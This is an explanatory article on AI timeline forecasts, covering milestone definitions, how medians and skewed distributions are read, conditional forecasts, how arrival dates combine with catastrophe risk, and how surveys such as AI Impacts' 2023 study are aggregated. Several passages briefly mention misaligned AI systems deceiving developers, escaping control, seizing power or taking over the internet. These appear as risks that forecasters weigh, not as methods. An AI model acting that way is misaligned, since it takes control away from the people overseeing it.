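# AI timelines: the case for around 2050, the case for catastrophe within years, and how forecasters argue about the date

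## What exactly is being dated, and what does a median date say?

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach some milestone well beyond its present abilities, usually human-level performance across most kinds of work or the ability to remake the economy. Researchers have published such forecasts since at least the 1980s, and those current in 2026 range from 2027 into the next century. Some forecasters add that such AI could lead to human extinction or a permanent loss of control. That is a separate question with its own evidence, and whether someone expects very powerful AI in 2028 or 2070 doesn't determine whether they think it will go well.

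Forecasters' dates are often hard to compare because they may refer to different events or mean different things by a date. One forecaster may use "2030" for the single most likely year, while another uses it for the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened.

### The milestones

The broadest milestone is transformative AI, which Holden Karnofsky of the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy defined in 2016 as AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. According to a review for the RAND Corporation by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), forecasters often replace this definition with something measurable, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Because the definition concerns effects on the world, a highly capable system that nobody deployed would not meet it.

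Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is defined by its ability to match or beat people across nearly all cognitive work. There is no agreed test for it. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work". Dan Hendrycks and colleagues took a well-educated adult as the standard and adapted psychological tests to ten areas of cognition. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. In February 2026 a piece in *Nature* argued that existing systems already counted as AGI. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), would set the bar higher but accepts that this is debatable. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which hikers can see clearly from the valley but struggle to locate as the mist thickens around them.

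The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a computer model of AI progress from the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, replaces AGI with several narrower milestones, each with a test. The easiest is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful for coding that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for that work. Working alone and using 5% of the company's computing power, it would have to keep the project moving as fast as human coders could without AI. Next comes the Superhuman AI Researcher, which also equals the best human researcher in "research taste", the judgment of which experiments are worth running. Then comes TED-AI (top-human-expert-dominating AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and is what the group means by AGI. Its test is whether, given a large technology company's resources and three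 months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States.

Superintelligence, the highest of these milestones, is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group defines "much better" as a gap above the best humans twice as large as the gap between the best humans and the median professional. Every milestone concerns capability, so an AI could reach any of them before a single worker lost a job. People may argue for some time about whether the Automated Coder has arrived, because its definition depends on a choice that no company is likely to face openly.

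In the AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Every task" includes plumbing and nursing as well as programming, so HLMI is harder to reach than AGI. It could be harder or easier to reach than superintelligence, which requires machines to outperform humans by a wide margin, but only on cognitive tasks. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom set a lower bar, using HLMI to mean machines that can carry out most human professions about as well as a typical person. Sarma and colleagues attach that wording to the AI Impacts results in one passage. Interpreting an HLMI date therefore requires checking which question the respondents answered.

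Transformative AI has no fixed place on this ladder, because time may pass between a capability and its effects. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; it is deployed in widely used products; and it begins to measurably change productivity, labor markets or security. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories adopted electricity. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. The delay may be shorter for AI than it was for electricity, because software spreads faster than wiring (ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months) and a sufficiently capable AI could help with its own deployment.

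### Reading a forecast

A careful forecaster spreads probability over many years. The year with the highest probability is the mode. Adding up the probabilities from now to a given date gives the cumulative probability, the chance that the milestone arrives by that date. If F(t) is the cumulative probability at date t, the median arrival date is the t at which F(t) = 0.5. The 80% interval runs from the date where F(t) = 0.1 to the date where F(t) = 0.9, which leaves a 20% chance that the milestone arrives outside it.

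Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the lead author of *AI 2027*, is one of the best-known advocates of early dates. Ord examined Kokotajlo's published distribution for TED-AI as it stood in early 2026. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that the milestone would come by then, so he thought it nearly three times as likely to come later. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord also divided the distribution by American presidential terms; the right-hand column adds up his figures.

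| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% | 28% |
| Next term, to January 2033 | 35% | 63% |
| The term after that, to January 2037 | 13% | 76% |
| Later terms | 24% | |

Kokotajlo's distribution puts just 35% of the probability on the four-year presidential term that contains 2030, though someone who hears only "2030" will probably picture something like 2029 to 2031. The most likely single year is 2028, which falls in the current term, even though the next term is more likely overall. Ord imagines a policymaker who has finally understood the chart and concludes that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen, and that it could be next year or six presidential terms away. Ord thinks this understates how much information the distribution contains but is still a much better summary than "4 years".

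In December 2025 Kokotajlo wrote of a 6% chance that there would be no AGI even in 2050. That does not quite fit with a 90% point later than 2050, which leaves at least 10% for the years beyond. The most likely explanation is that he was using "AGI" loosely to mean the whole bundle of milestones, as the group says it sometimes does.

Confusing the mode with the median has already produced misleading news. In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his date for AI catastrophe. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explains that the reporters had compared the group's old modal year, 2027, with the new model's output when every input was set to its median value. That output need not equal the median of the model's simulated futures, and the inputs were those of Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland.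 Kokotajlo's own median had moved later, from 2028 when the scenario appeared in April 2025 to December 2030, but it had already passed 2027 before publication. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Lifland said the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began.

His dates have since moved back toward the present. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved the TED-AI medians about a year and a half earlier. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

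### Why the distributions lean to the right

Like Kokotajlo's, almost every published timeline rises steeply to an early peak and then has a long tail into later decades. Ord finds this shape in the forecasts of people who disagree sharply about the median. Part of the reason is that a milestone that has not been reached can only come in the future, with no limit on how late.

Uncertainty about the speed of progress also spreads the possible dates further after the median than before it. Suppose 12 units of progress remain, and a forecaster thinks speeds of 1, 2 and 3 units a year are equally likely. The speeds are evenly spaced, but the waiting times are 12, 6 and 4 years, so the slow case is six years later than the middle one and the fast case only two years earlier. The median wait is 6 years and the mean is about 7.3.

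Progress may also slow if the milestone does not come soon. AI companies have been increasing their computing power and staff very quickly, and the AI Futures Project sees a significant chance that limits on chip production, investment, recruitment or energy will slow that growth. If that happens before the milestone is reached, each later year will bring less progress, so the remaining probability will be spread over more years.

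At the end of 2025, Lifland's forecast for the Automated Coder had its 10% point in mid-2027, its median in mid-2032 and its 90% point in 2085. The median is five years after the 10% point and more than fifty years before the 90% point. A common rule of thumb estimates the mean by weighting these three points 30%, 40% and 30%, which gives about 2047, some fourteen years after the median. The estimate is rough for a distribution this lopsided, but it shows how far a long tail can pull the mean. If a forecaster gives any probability to "never", the forecast has no finite mean, which is a good reason to report medians.

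### Forecasts with a condition attached

A conditional forecast depends on an assumption that people can easily leave out when they repeat the date. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Brendan Halstead acknowledged that they had been unclear about whether their forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns such as government intervention. Their documentation implied that the forecasts did, but some of them had been assuming there would be no such slowdowns. They decided to forecast what happens if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Their November dates also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

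A median that assumes no slowdown can be much earlier than an unconditional one. A forecaster might give a 60% chance of arrival by 2030 if nobody slows development, a 20% chance if somebody does, and a 25% chance that somebody will. Her unconditional probability of arrival by 2030 is then 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.50, so her median is 2030. If she assumed no slowdown, her median would be earlier.

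Another common condition is that the milestone arrives before 2100, and some of the expert dates near 2050 depend on it. This condition also makes the median date earlier. If someone thinks there is an 80% chance of arrival this century, her conditional median is the year by which she thinks there is a 40% chance that the milestone will have arrived. So people who doubt that the milestone will come this century can still report a date in the middle of it.

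### The same question with a different milestone

The 2023 AI Impacts survey shows how much a median date can depend on the choice of milestone. The median was 2047 for HLMI but 2116 for "full automation of labor", the point at which all human occupations become fully automatable. Sarma and colleagues explain that the second milestone requires economic deployment as well as capability. That explanation seems too generous to the respondents, because "automatable" describes what machines could do, whether or not employers have bought them. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task ought to be able to do every job. At least some of the 69-year gap must therefore come from how the question was put, and neither date should be taken as the considered view of the field.

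The forecast date can depend on cost as much as on ability. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimate the chance of AI that can perform nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They point out that superhuman AGI would fail this test if it were expensive, and so would cheap AGI with uneven abilities. Kokotajlo's milestone could therefore arrive in 2030 and theirs still not have arrived by 2043. But their choice of milestone only partly explains their low figure. They also multiply the probabilities of a series of necessary steps, and ten steps at 60% each have a joint probability of only about 0.6%. Slightly too much pessimism at each step would be enough to produce a very small number.

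For the AI Futures forecasters, changing the milestone moves the date much less. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's medians for the Automated Coder and TED-AI were about a year apart, and Lifland's were two to three years apart. They expect automated coding to speed up the research that leads to later milestones. A forecaster who doubts this speedup will put the milestones further apart, so the spacing is also in dispute.

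Ord's median is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years, and he gave the same median in an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin. His milestone requires both a capability and an effect: the AI must be powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend), and it must be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. That definition may explain part of the eight-year gap between his date and Kokotajlo's.

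Forecasters disagree about dates even when they use the same definition. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 and the other two medians were much later, although the three distributions overlapped a good deal. Ord reports that by March 2026 Kokotajlo's forecast had shifted later and Erdil's earlier, but Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work was still 2045.

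## How does expecting AI around 2050 differ from expecting doom soon?

A median date of 2050 is an estimate of when transformative AI will arrive. Near-term doom is the informal name for the view that human extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI is likely within roughly a decade unless development slows. People who hold this view think both that transformative AI is coming soon and that its arrival will probably end badly. Someone can reject near-term doom because she believes the technology is decades away or because she believes people will manage it. A median of 2050 doesn't show whether she believes people will manage it, and she may still expect a disaster at a later date.

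An early date doesn't settle the second question either. Writing for Forethought, Ord observed that AI's boosters and the people who fear extinction both talk a lot about short timelines because a world transformed within a few years would matter enormously, even if it isn't the most likely case.

### Multiplying a date by a risk

For any year T, the two answers combine as follows:

Chance of catastrophe by T = chance of arrival by T × chance of catastrophe given arrival by T

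The last term is the conditional risk. For simplicity, the formula leaves out disasters that people might cause with weaker AI before the milestone. It also dates any catastrophe to when AI reaches the milestone, although an AI might escape human control years before anyone came to harm.

Two invented forecasters, Anna and Ben, both put the conditional risk of catastrophe at 60%. Anna gives a 55% chance of AI arriving by 2030, and Ben gives 15%. Anna's chance of catastrophe by 2030 is therefore 0.55 × 0.60 = 0.33, and Ben's is 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.09. They disagree only about when AI will arrive, not how dangerous it is, but anyone who saw only the 33% and 9% would probably conclude that Anna thinks AI is far more dangerous than Ben does.

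If T is 2060 instead, and Anna gives a 95% chance of arrival by then and Ben 85%, their chances of catastrophe become 57% and 51%, and the gap between them shrinks from 24 points to 6. Ben expects more years of safety than Anna, which matters a lot to anyone alive in those years, but he is nearly as pessimistic as she is about the eventual outcome.

That result depends on the conditional risk staying at 60% whenever AI arrives. If both forecasters instead think a later arrival would be safer, each has to multiply the probability of AI arriving in each period by the conditional risk for that period, then add up the products.

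| Period of arrival | Conditional risk | Anna's chance of arrival | Ben's chance of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 2030 | 60% | 55% | 15% |
| 2031–2045 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 2046–2060 | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| **Catastrophe by 2060** | | **47%** | **29%** |

Ben's total drops from 51% to 29%, while Anna's drops only from 57% to 47%, because most of her probability is in the years when the risk is highest. Apart from the chance that the milestone never comes, a later date lowers the total risk only if the conditional risk falls with time; otherwise it just postpones the risk.

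Forecasters disagree about whether AI that arrives later is less likely to cause a catastrophe. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that even one or two extra years before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent them on alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone seriously or act coherently in the world, so studying them would have taught developers little about controlling stronger ones. On this account, extra time is useful once models are capable enough to misbehave in ways developers can learn from. By the same reasoning, a twenty-year stall at the level of 2023 models would have greatly delayed AI's arrival while hardly reducing the risk of catastrophe once it arrived.

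Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risk that superintelligence could destroy humanity, is less hopeful that extra time would help. *Transcript*, by the forum user gustaf (2026), records an August 2026 debate in which Yudkowsky told the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving that aligning superintelligence was "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving signalled strong disagreement. If Yudkowsky is right, a decade's delay wouldn't help unless institutions changed a great deal in the meantime.

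Conditions might also change for the worse. Ord describes a possible 2035 in which export controls have pushed China to build a strong chip industry, different companies lead the field, and the people who warned about AI have lost their influence because nothing dramatic happened. He also thinks public feeling about AI could be very strong by then, which would change what regulation is politically possible. It isn't obvious whether these changes would raise or lower the conditional risk.

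### Kokotajlo and Erdil in November 2026

In practice, forecasters who disagree about one of the two factors usually disagree about the other too. The clearest current statement of the contrast is *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), podcast host Dwarkesh Patel's conversation with Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who is now a researcher at Google DeepMind.

Patel began by saying that Kokotajlo thinks AI is likely to kill everyone within the next few years, while Erdil thinks it won't. He suggested that much of the difference came down to timelines. Kokotajlo replied that he does not think "we will probably all be dead in a couple years". He thinks that by then people will probably have lost control and misaligned AIs will be "running the show", unless the AI companies slow down substantially. Patel had left out that condition and had described the outcome as death rather than loss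 of control, which might or might not lead to death.

Erdil said he and Kokotajlo disagree about dates mainly because they differ on how likely an intelligence explosion driven by software alone is. In that scenario, AI systems improve AI research using a fixed stock of chips, and the field makes something like ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Kokotajlo thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, though it could be 2028 or 2029, and he expects progress to accelerate afterwards, probably by a lot.

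Patel describes their views a little differently in his written introduction to the episode. He puts Erdil's figure at around 20% for AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, and writes that Kokotajlo "of course, expects superintelligence next year". The claim about Kokotajlo is firmer than what he said, and firmer than the forecast he had published earlier that month with Lifland and colleagues, who gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

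Patel's emphasis on timelines is fair when considering risk over the next three years. Even if Erdil were certain that an intelligence explosion would end in catastrophe, his estimate of the risk from one in that period could not exceed 20%. Kokotajlo's "probably" requires both a high chance of arrival and a high risk of catastrophe given arrival. If he gave arrival a 60% chance, the conditional risk would have to be above 83% for the product to pass one half. So he either thinks arrival is much more likely than "over 50%" suggests, or thinks that development at full speed nearly always ends in loss of control. He may also have been speaking loosely, without multiplying the probabilities.

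Even if the two agreed on when advanced AI will arrive, they would still disagree about how dangerous it would be. Patel describes a second crux, about how AIs that far outnumber and outthink people would treat them, and whether the fact that today's AIs mostly seem nice is good evidence of how later ones would behave.

Patel had expected a debate, but they agreed on more than he anticipated. Both said that the gap between their probabilities is not huge, and that at either probability the situation is extreme enough that civilization needs a sensible plan. They also agreed that the United States should stop antagonizing China if a good outcome will require a global treaty. But Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development.

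Erdil, the best-known advocate of a later date, still expects notable advances in the next few years. By the end of 2027, he expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam, and AI that can control robots well enough to do simple jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. His median for full automation is now 2040, about fourteen years away. That is five years earlier than the median Ord reported for remote work, although the two milestones may not be identical.

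### The other two combinations

Early or late arrival can go with a dangerous or a manageable outcome, which makes four combinations. Kokotajlo and Erdil represent two of them.

| Combination | Person | On arrival | On the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, dangerous | Daniel Kokotajlo | Over 50% for an intelligence explosion within about three years (November 2026) | Loss of control probable without a substantial slowdown (November 2026) |
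| Early, dangerous | Paul Christiano | One in three within a year, without a slowdown (November 2026) | 50% chance of disaster at full speed (November 2026) |
| Early, manageable | Dario Amodei | Could be two years away (January 2026) | 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" (September 2025) |
| Late, manageable | Ege Erdil | Median of 2040 for full automation (November 2026) | Less worried; no figure |
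| Late, dangerous | Toby Ord comes nearest | Median of 2038 (March 2026) | No figure |

Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gives separate estimates for how soon superintelligence could arrive and how likely it is to end in disaster. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives a one-in-three chance that, on the current trajectory, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) paraphrases him as giving a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. Multiplying the two gives about a 17% chance that superintelligence arrives within the year and ends in disaster. This assumes that the 50% applies to an arrival that soon, and Christiano may well think the fastest case is riskier than the average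 one.

Amodei's position, which gives disaster one chance in four, is hopeful compared with expecting doom soon. In January 2025 he said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027, and a month later he said "almost certainly no later than 2030". Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* points out that the probability behind the earlier date is unclear, because some of his and Anthropic's statements suggest more than 50% and others don't. In January 2026, Semafor summarized his latest essay as saying that world-transforming AI could be two years away and that disaster was plausible but not inevitable. In that essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) called the belief in inevitable doom both false and self-fulfilling, and wrote that he believed deeply in humanity's ability to prevail.

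He has since become more worried. In September 2026 he wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, and that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. But in November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and that a pause is infeasible and undesirable, though he wants the industry to slow down. That same month, Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues called for an industry-wide pause. They and Amodei both expect very powerful AI soon, so most of their disagreement about a pause must come from something other than the date.

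If Amodei is right that the risk depends on choices, every estimate of conditional risk depends partly on a guess about what companies and governments will do. Christiano gave his 50% on the assumption that nobody slows down. Amodei stated no condition for his 25%, so he may already have allowed for some of the caution he is asking for, and the two estimates could be closer than they look.

It is hard to find anyone in 2026 who predicts both a late arrival of AI and a high risk of catastrophe. Ord comes closest. His milestone includes the ability to take over the world, and he counts himself among those working to avoid catastrophic risks from AI. He gives only about a one-in-five chance that such AI will arrive in the next five years, but he doesn't attach a probability of disaster to his dates. Yudkowsky's pessimism would also fit a late arrival, because it rests on the difficulty of alignment.

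This position used to be more common. Ord cites Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who recalls that before ChatGPT a "short" timeline meant 10 to 20 years. She says people who held one argued for starting work at once because preparation could take that long. Kokotajlo's median was about 2050 in early 2020, according to the AI Futures Project, and Lifland's was 2060 in 2021. Both have since moved their dates decades earlier.

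Early dates and high risk are separate claims, but there are reasons for them to go together. A forecaster who expects automated research to speed up progress sharply will expect the milestone sooner and expect people to have less time to notice and correct mistakes. Selection may also contribute. In 2021 Lifland leaned towards later dates because he suspected that people drawn to AI safety were biased towards early ones, or had entered the field because they already expected AI soon. If he was right, the number of people who believe both claims is poor evidence that one implies the other.

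### Why press and public debate merge the two

Public discussion often reduces the subject to "p(doom)", slang for a person's probability that AI will lead to catastrophe. Amodei gave his 25% when Axios's chief executive, Jim VandeHei, asked him for this number on stage, though he said he hated the term. Axios, in *Amodei on AI* (2025), defined it as the probability that AI destroys humanity, but Amodei's answer was about things going "really, really badly". His January essay discussed AI seizing power, but also autocratic repression and homemade bioweapons, either of which humanity could survive.

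A year later Axios, in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), collected other people's figures. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy had said 99.99%, Elon Musk around 20% and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton 10–20%, while Yann LeCun, another pioneer, thought doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some people who give such numbers mean extinction, and others mean the collapse of civilization or a loss of control. On the same day Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), called "doom" a catch-all for everything from criminals weaponizing AI to systems slipping beyond human control. None of the figures has a deadline, and it is unclear whether they assume superintelligence arrives. Hinton's 10–20% could be his conditional risk or his total risk. If he gave superintelligence only a 50% chance of ever arriving, a total of 20% would imply a conditional risk of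 40%.

Scenarios merge the questions in another way, because a story needs both a date and an ending. *AI 2027* follows AI development year by year, and in its darker version superintelligence wipes out humanity around 2030. Ross Douthat, introducing Kokotajlo on Interesting Times, called him the "herald of the apocalypse" and said his forecast suggested that some kind of machine god might arrive by 2027, bringing either utopia or a threat to kill everyone. Douthat mentioned both outcomes, but listeners could easily conclude that the AI and its consequences would arrive on the same date.

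Newspapers made this mistake too in January 2026, in the same stories that confused a most likely year with a median. The Guardian's article, which the Irish Examiner ran as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, began by saying that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom" because he now thought AI would take longer to learn to code autonomously. The Independent wrote of a "doom timeline", and Inc's headline began "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027". Kokotajlo had changed his mind about how fast AI was progressing, which gave readers no new reason to think that AI would be safe or unsafe when it came.

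In its corrections to these articles, the AI Futures Project also objected to the suggestion that it had been confident about 2027, but it did not list the merging of date and outcome as an error. Its own history of Kokotajlo's AGI medians mixes the two in one place. The entry for November 2020 relies on his statement that there was about a 50% chance of "the point of no return" by 2030. That phrase seems to refer to when people would lose the chance to change the outcome, which might happen before or after AGI exists.

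In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) separates the views common among AI safety researchers into three claims: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world soon after it arrives. He points out that each claim covers both where AI is heading and how fast, so a critic can accept the direction and doubt the speed. None of the three claims is about danger, so a reader could accept them all in full and still think the transformation would go well.

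When people merge the questions, a missed date can also discredit a warning about danger. Ord expects some of this in 2027, because so many people heard of *AI 2027* as a precise prediction. If the year passes without an intelligence explosion, that will be evidence against the earliest dates, but only very weak evidence about whether people could control a superintelligence that arrived in 2035.

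## How do surveys and panels arrive at dates near 2050?

Kokotajlo, Erdil and Ord each chose their own dates and can explain why. Most dates near 2050 instead come from large groups, and a group's headline year may be one that no member gave. Turning hundreds or thousands of answers into a single year requires choices, some of which can move that year by decades.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an early poll on AI timelines, a short questionnaire sent to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) an even chance of arriving around 2040 to 2050 and expected superintelligence less than 30 years after that. AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, later got a very similar date for a much harder version of HLMI, which covers every task and not just most professions. Because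 the definitions differ, the similar dates don't mean that expert opinion stayed the same for a decade.

### From a questionnaire to a year

The best-known date, 2047, comes from a survey that AI Impacts ran in autumn 2023, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The researchers approached people who had published in the previous year at any of six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal), and 2,778 took part. To keep the questionnaire short, they gave each person only some of the questions, so 1,714 people answered the ones used for the HLMI forecast.

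Press reports rarely mention some of the instructions in the survey question. Respondents had to ignore any part of a task where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. They had to "think feasibility, not adoption", so a machine that nobody bought would still count. They also had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which makes 2047 a conditional forecast. A respondent who feared a world war in the 2030s was supposed to disregard that risk.

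Grace and colleagues gave half the respondents three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked how many years it would take for HLMI to become that likely. They gave the other half three periods (10, 20 and 40 years) and asked how likely HLMI was within each. Adamczewski's reanalysis, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), gives the raw answers. Among people given probabilities, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years. Among people given periods, the median chance of HLMI within 20 years was only 30%, and the median didn't reach 50% until 40 years.

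Three points don't make a full distribution, so Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers. They used the gamma distribution, a family of lopsided curves that start at zero and tail off slowly to the right. Two numbers determine a gamma curve, so it can pass exactly through two of a respondent's points but usually not all three.

Finally, Grace and colleagues combined the curves by taking the mean of all respondents' cumulative probabilities for each future year. The date they reported is the year in which that mean reaches 50%.

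Suppose the survey had only five respondents, and their curves gave HLMI a 5%, 20%, 45%, 85% and 95% chance of arriving by 2047. The average is 50%, so the group's date would be 2047, although only two of the five think HLMI is more likely than not to arrive by then. A report that "most researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" would be wrong about this group, and the real survey doesn't support that claim either.

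When the years people gave are averaged, a few enormous answers distort the result. The mean answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310 years, and for a 90% chance it was about 457,000 years. Averaging probabilities avoids this distortion because every answer must be between 0% and 100%.

### The curve hardly matters, but the averaging does

Tom Adamczewski, who builds software for describing probability distributions, reanalyzed the 2023 answers for AI Impacts to see how much these steps affected the result. He found that the gamma curves fitted some people's answers very badly. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, which left a one in ten chance that it would take longer, but the fitted curve reduced that chance to about one in 5,000.

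Some of the fits were poor because Grace and colleagues minimized the squared difference between the stated and fitted probabilities. This treats a five-point miss near 99% as no worse than one near 50%, even though five points near 99% is the difference between near certainty and real doubt. Adamczewski estimates that this method produced extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the answers. When he replaced the gamma distribution with flexible curves that pass through all three points, the group's forecast barely changed. He isn't sure why the effect is so small, though most of the original fits were acceptable.

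The method of combining the curves has a large effect on the forecast. An analyst could take the middle probability for each year instead of the average. In the invented group of five, the middle value for 2047 is 45%, so the group's date would be slightly later. The two methods differ more for years further from that date. For 2031, the five might give 0%, 1%, 5%, 30% and 60%, which average 19% but have a middle value of 5%. For 2100, they might give 20%, 90%, 97%, 100% and 100%, which average 81% but have a middle value of 97%. A few people who expect very early dates raise the average for near years, and a few skeptics lower it for distant ones. In every question Adamczewski plotted, the middle value gave a more confident forecast, with less chance of a very early or very late arrival.

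Some forecasting researchers recommend a third option, which is to convert each probability to odds and take the geometric mean (multiply n values together and take the nth root). This method is more sensitive to extreme answers than the ordinary average. If two people give 1% and 10%, and the first person changes her answer to 0.1%, the ordinary average only falls from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. But the method fails when anyone answers 0%, because a single zero makes the whole result zero, and for nearly every year somebody's curve is at 0% or 100%. Adamczewski could use it only by capping the extreme answers, and the result then depended on where he put the cap.

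None of these methods is clearly correct. A respondent who says 0.1% may have good reasons or may just be overconfident, and the survey doesn't show whether to trust her answer.

### Tasks, occupations and the missing 69 years

The same procedure gave 2116 for the full automation of labor, 69 years later than for HLMI. This version of the question went to 774 respondents. Because Grace and colleagues generally gave different versions of a question to different random subsets of the sample, the gap probably comes more from differences between the questions than from differences between the respondents.

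The gap also exceeded sixty years in both 2016 and 2022. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median answer in 2016 for a 50% chance of full automation was 100 years.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap between the forecasts for HLMI and for full automation of labor, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question included the instruction to assume that science continues undisrupted. Some respondents may have forgotten that the question was about feasibility and pictured employers actually replacing everyone. Others may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".

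The order of the questions may matter most. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just imagined the hardest case will probably give a later date than someone who has read an abstract definition. The later date could therefore reflect more thought. But respondents may not have been good at picking the hardest case. They most often named computer and mathematical work, with 91 suggestions against 56 for healthcare practitioners, perhaps because they knew the difficulties of their own field best.

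Taken literally, the two dates imply a strange future, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked in *AI Impacts Survey* whether respondents really expect AI that can do everything better than people, including AI research, to exist for several generations while the world stays normal. More likely, few of them had thought through what the years after HLMI would be like.

Readers who know only one of the two dates nearly always know the earlier one, which is for HLMI. Adamczewski checked the first twenty articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 results. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both that and the date for occupations, and thirteen gave neither. AI researchers' reputation for expecting human-level AI around 2050 therefore depends partly on which question other writers chose to quote.

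His own solution was to treat the two questions as versions of one, weight them equally, and take the middle value for each year.

| Question and method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks (HLMI), average probability | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, average probability | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, middle probability | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

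(His recalculation puts the median for occupations at 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

Adamczewski's figure of 2073 is too tentative to count as a correction of 2047. He has moderate confidence that combining the questions is an improvement, but "very low" confidence that the middle value is better than the average. He chose the middle value because it gives the same answer whether an analyst works with probabilities or with years. Another objection is that a blend of two incompatible answers represents nobody's opinion. He replies that Grace and colleagues had already blended two question formats that disagree, fixed probabilities and fixed periods, so anyone who rejects his blend on principle should reject 2047 too. That seems right, because the original method produced 2047 as a compromise between two dates for a 50% chance of HLMI. People given probabilities put it 17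 years away, in 2040, and people given periods put it 34 years away, in 2057.

The reason the format matters so much is unclear. Asking people to name the year by which an event has a 90% chance of happening may nudge them to assume that it will happen, whereas people asked for its chance within the next ten years can easily answer 0%. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate.

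Respondents also disagreed far more than a single date suggests. On the combined question, the chance of full automation by 2048 was below 1% in a quarter of the curves and above 60% in another quarter. For the automation of all occupations by 2080 or 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of answers near zero and another near certainty, so an average of about 50% would match almost nobody's answer. The published charts can hide this spread because the narrow band around the line shows how precisely the survey measured the average, not how much people differed. The respondents may not have known how divided they were. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about HLMI, only 10% said "a lot".

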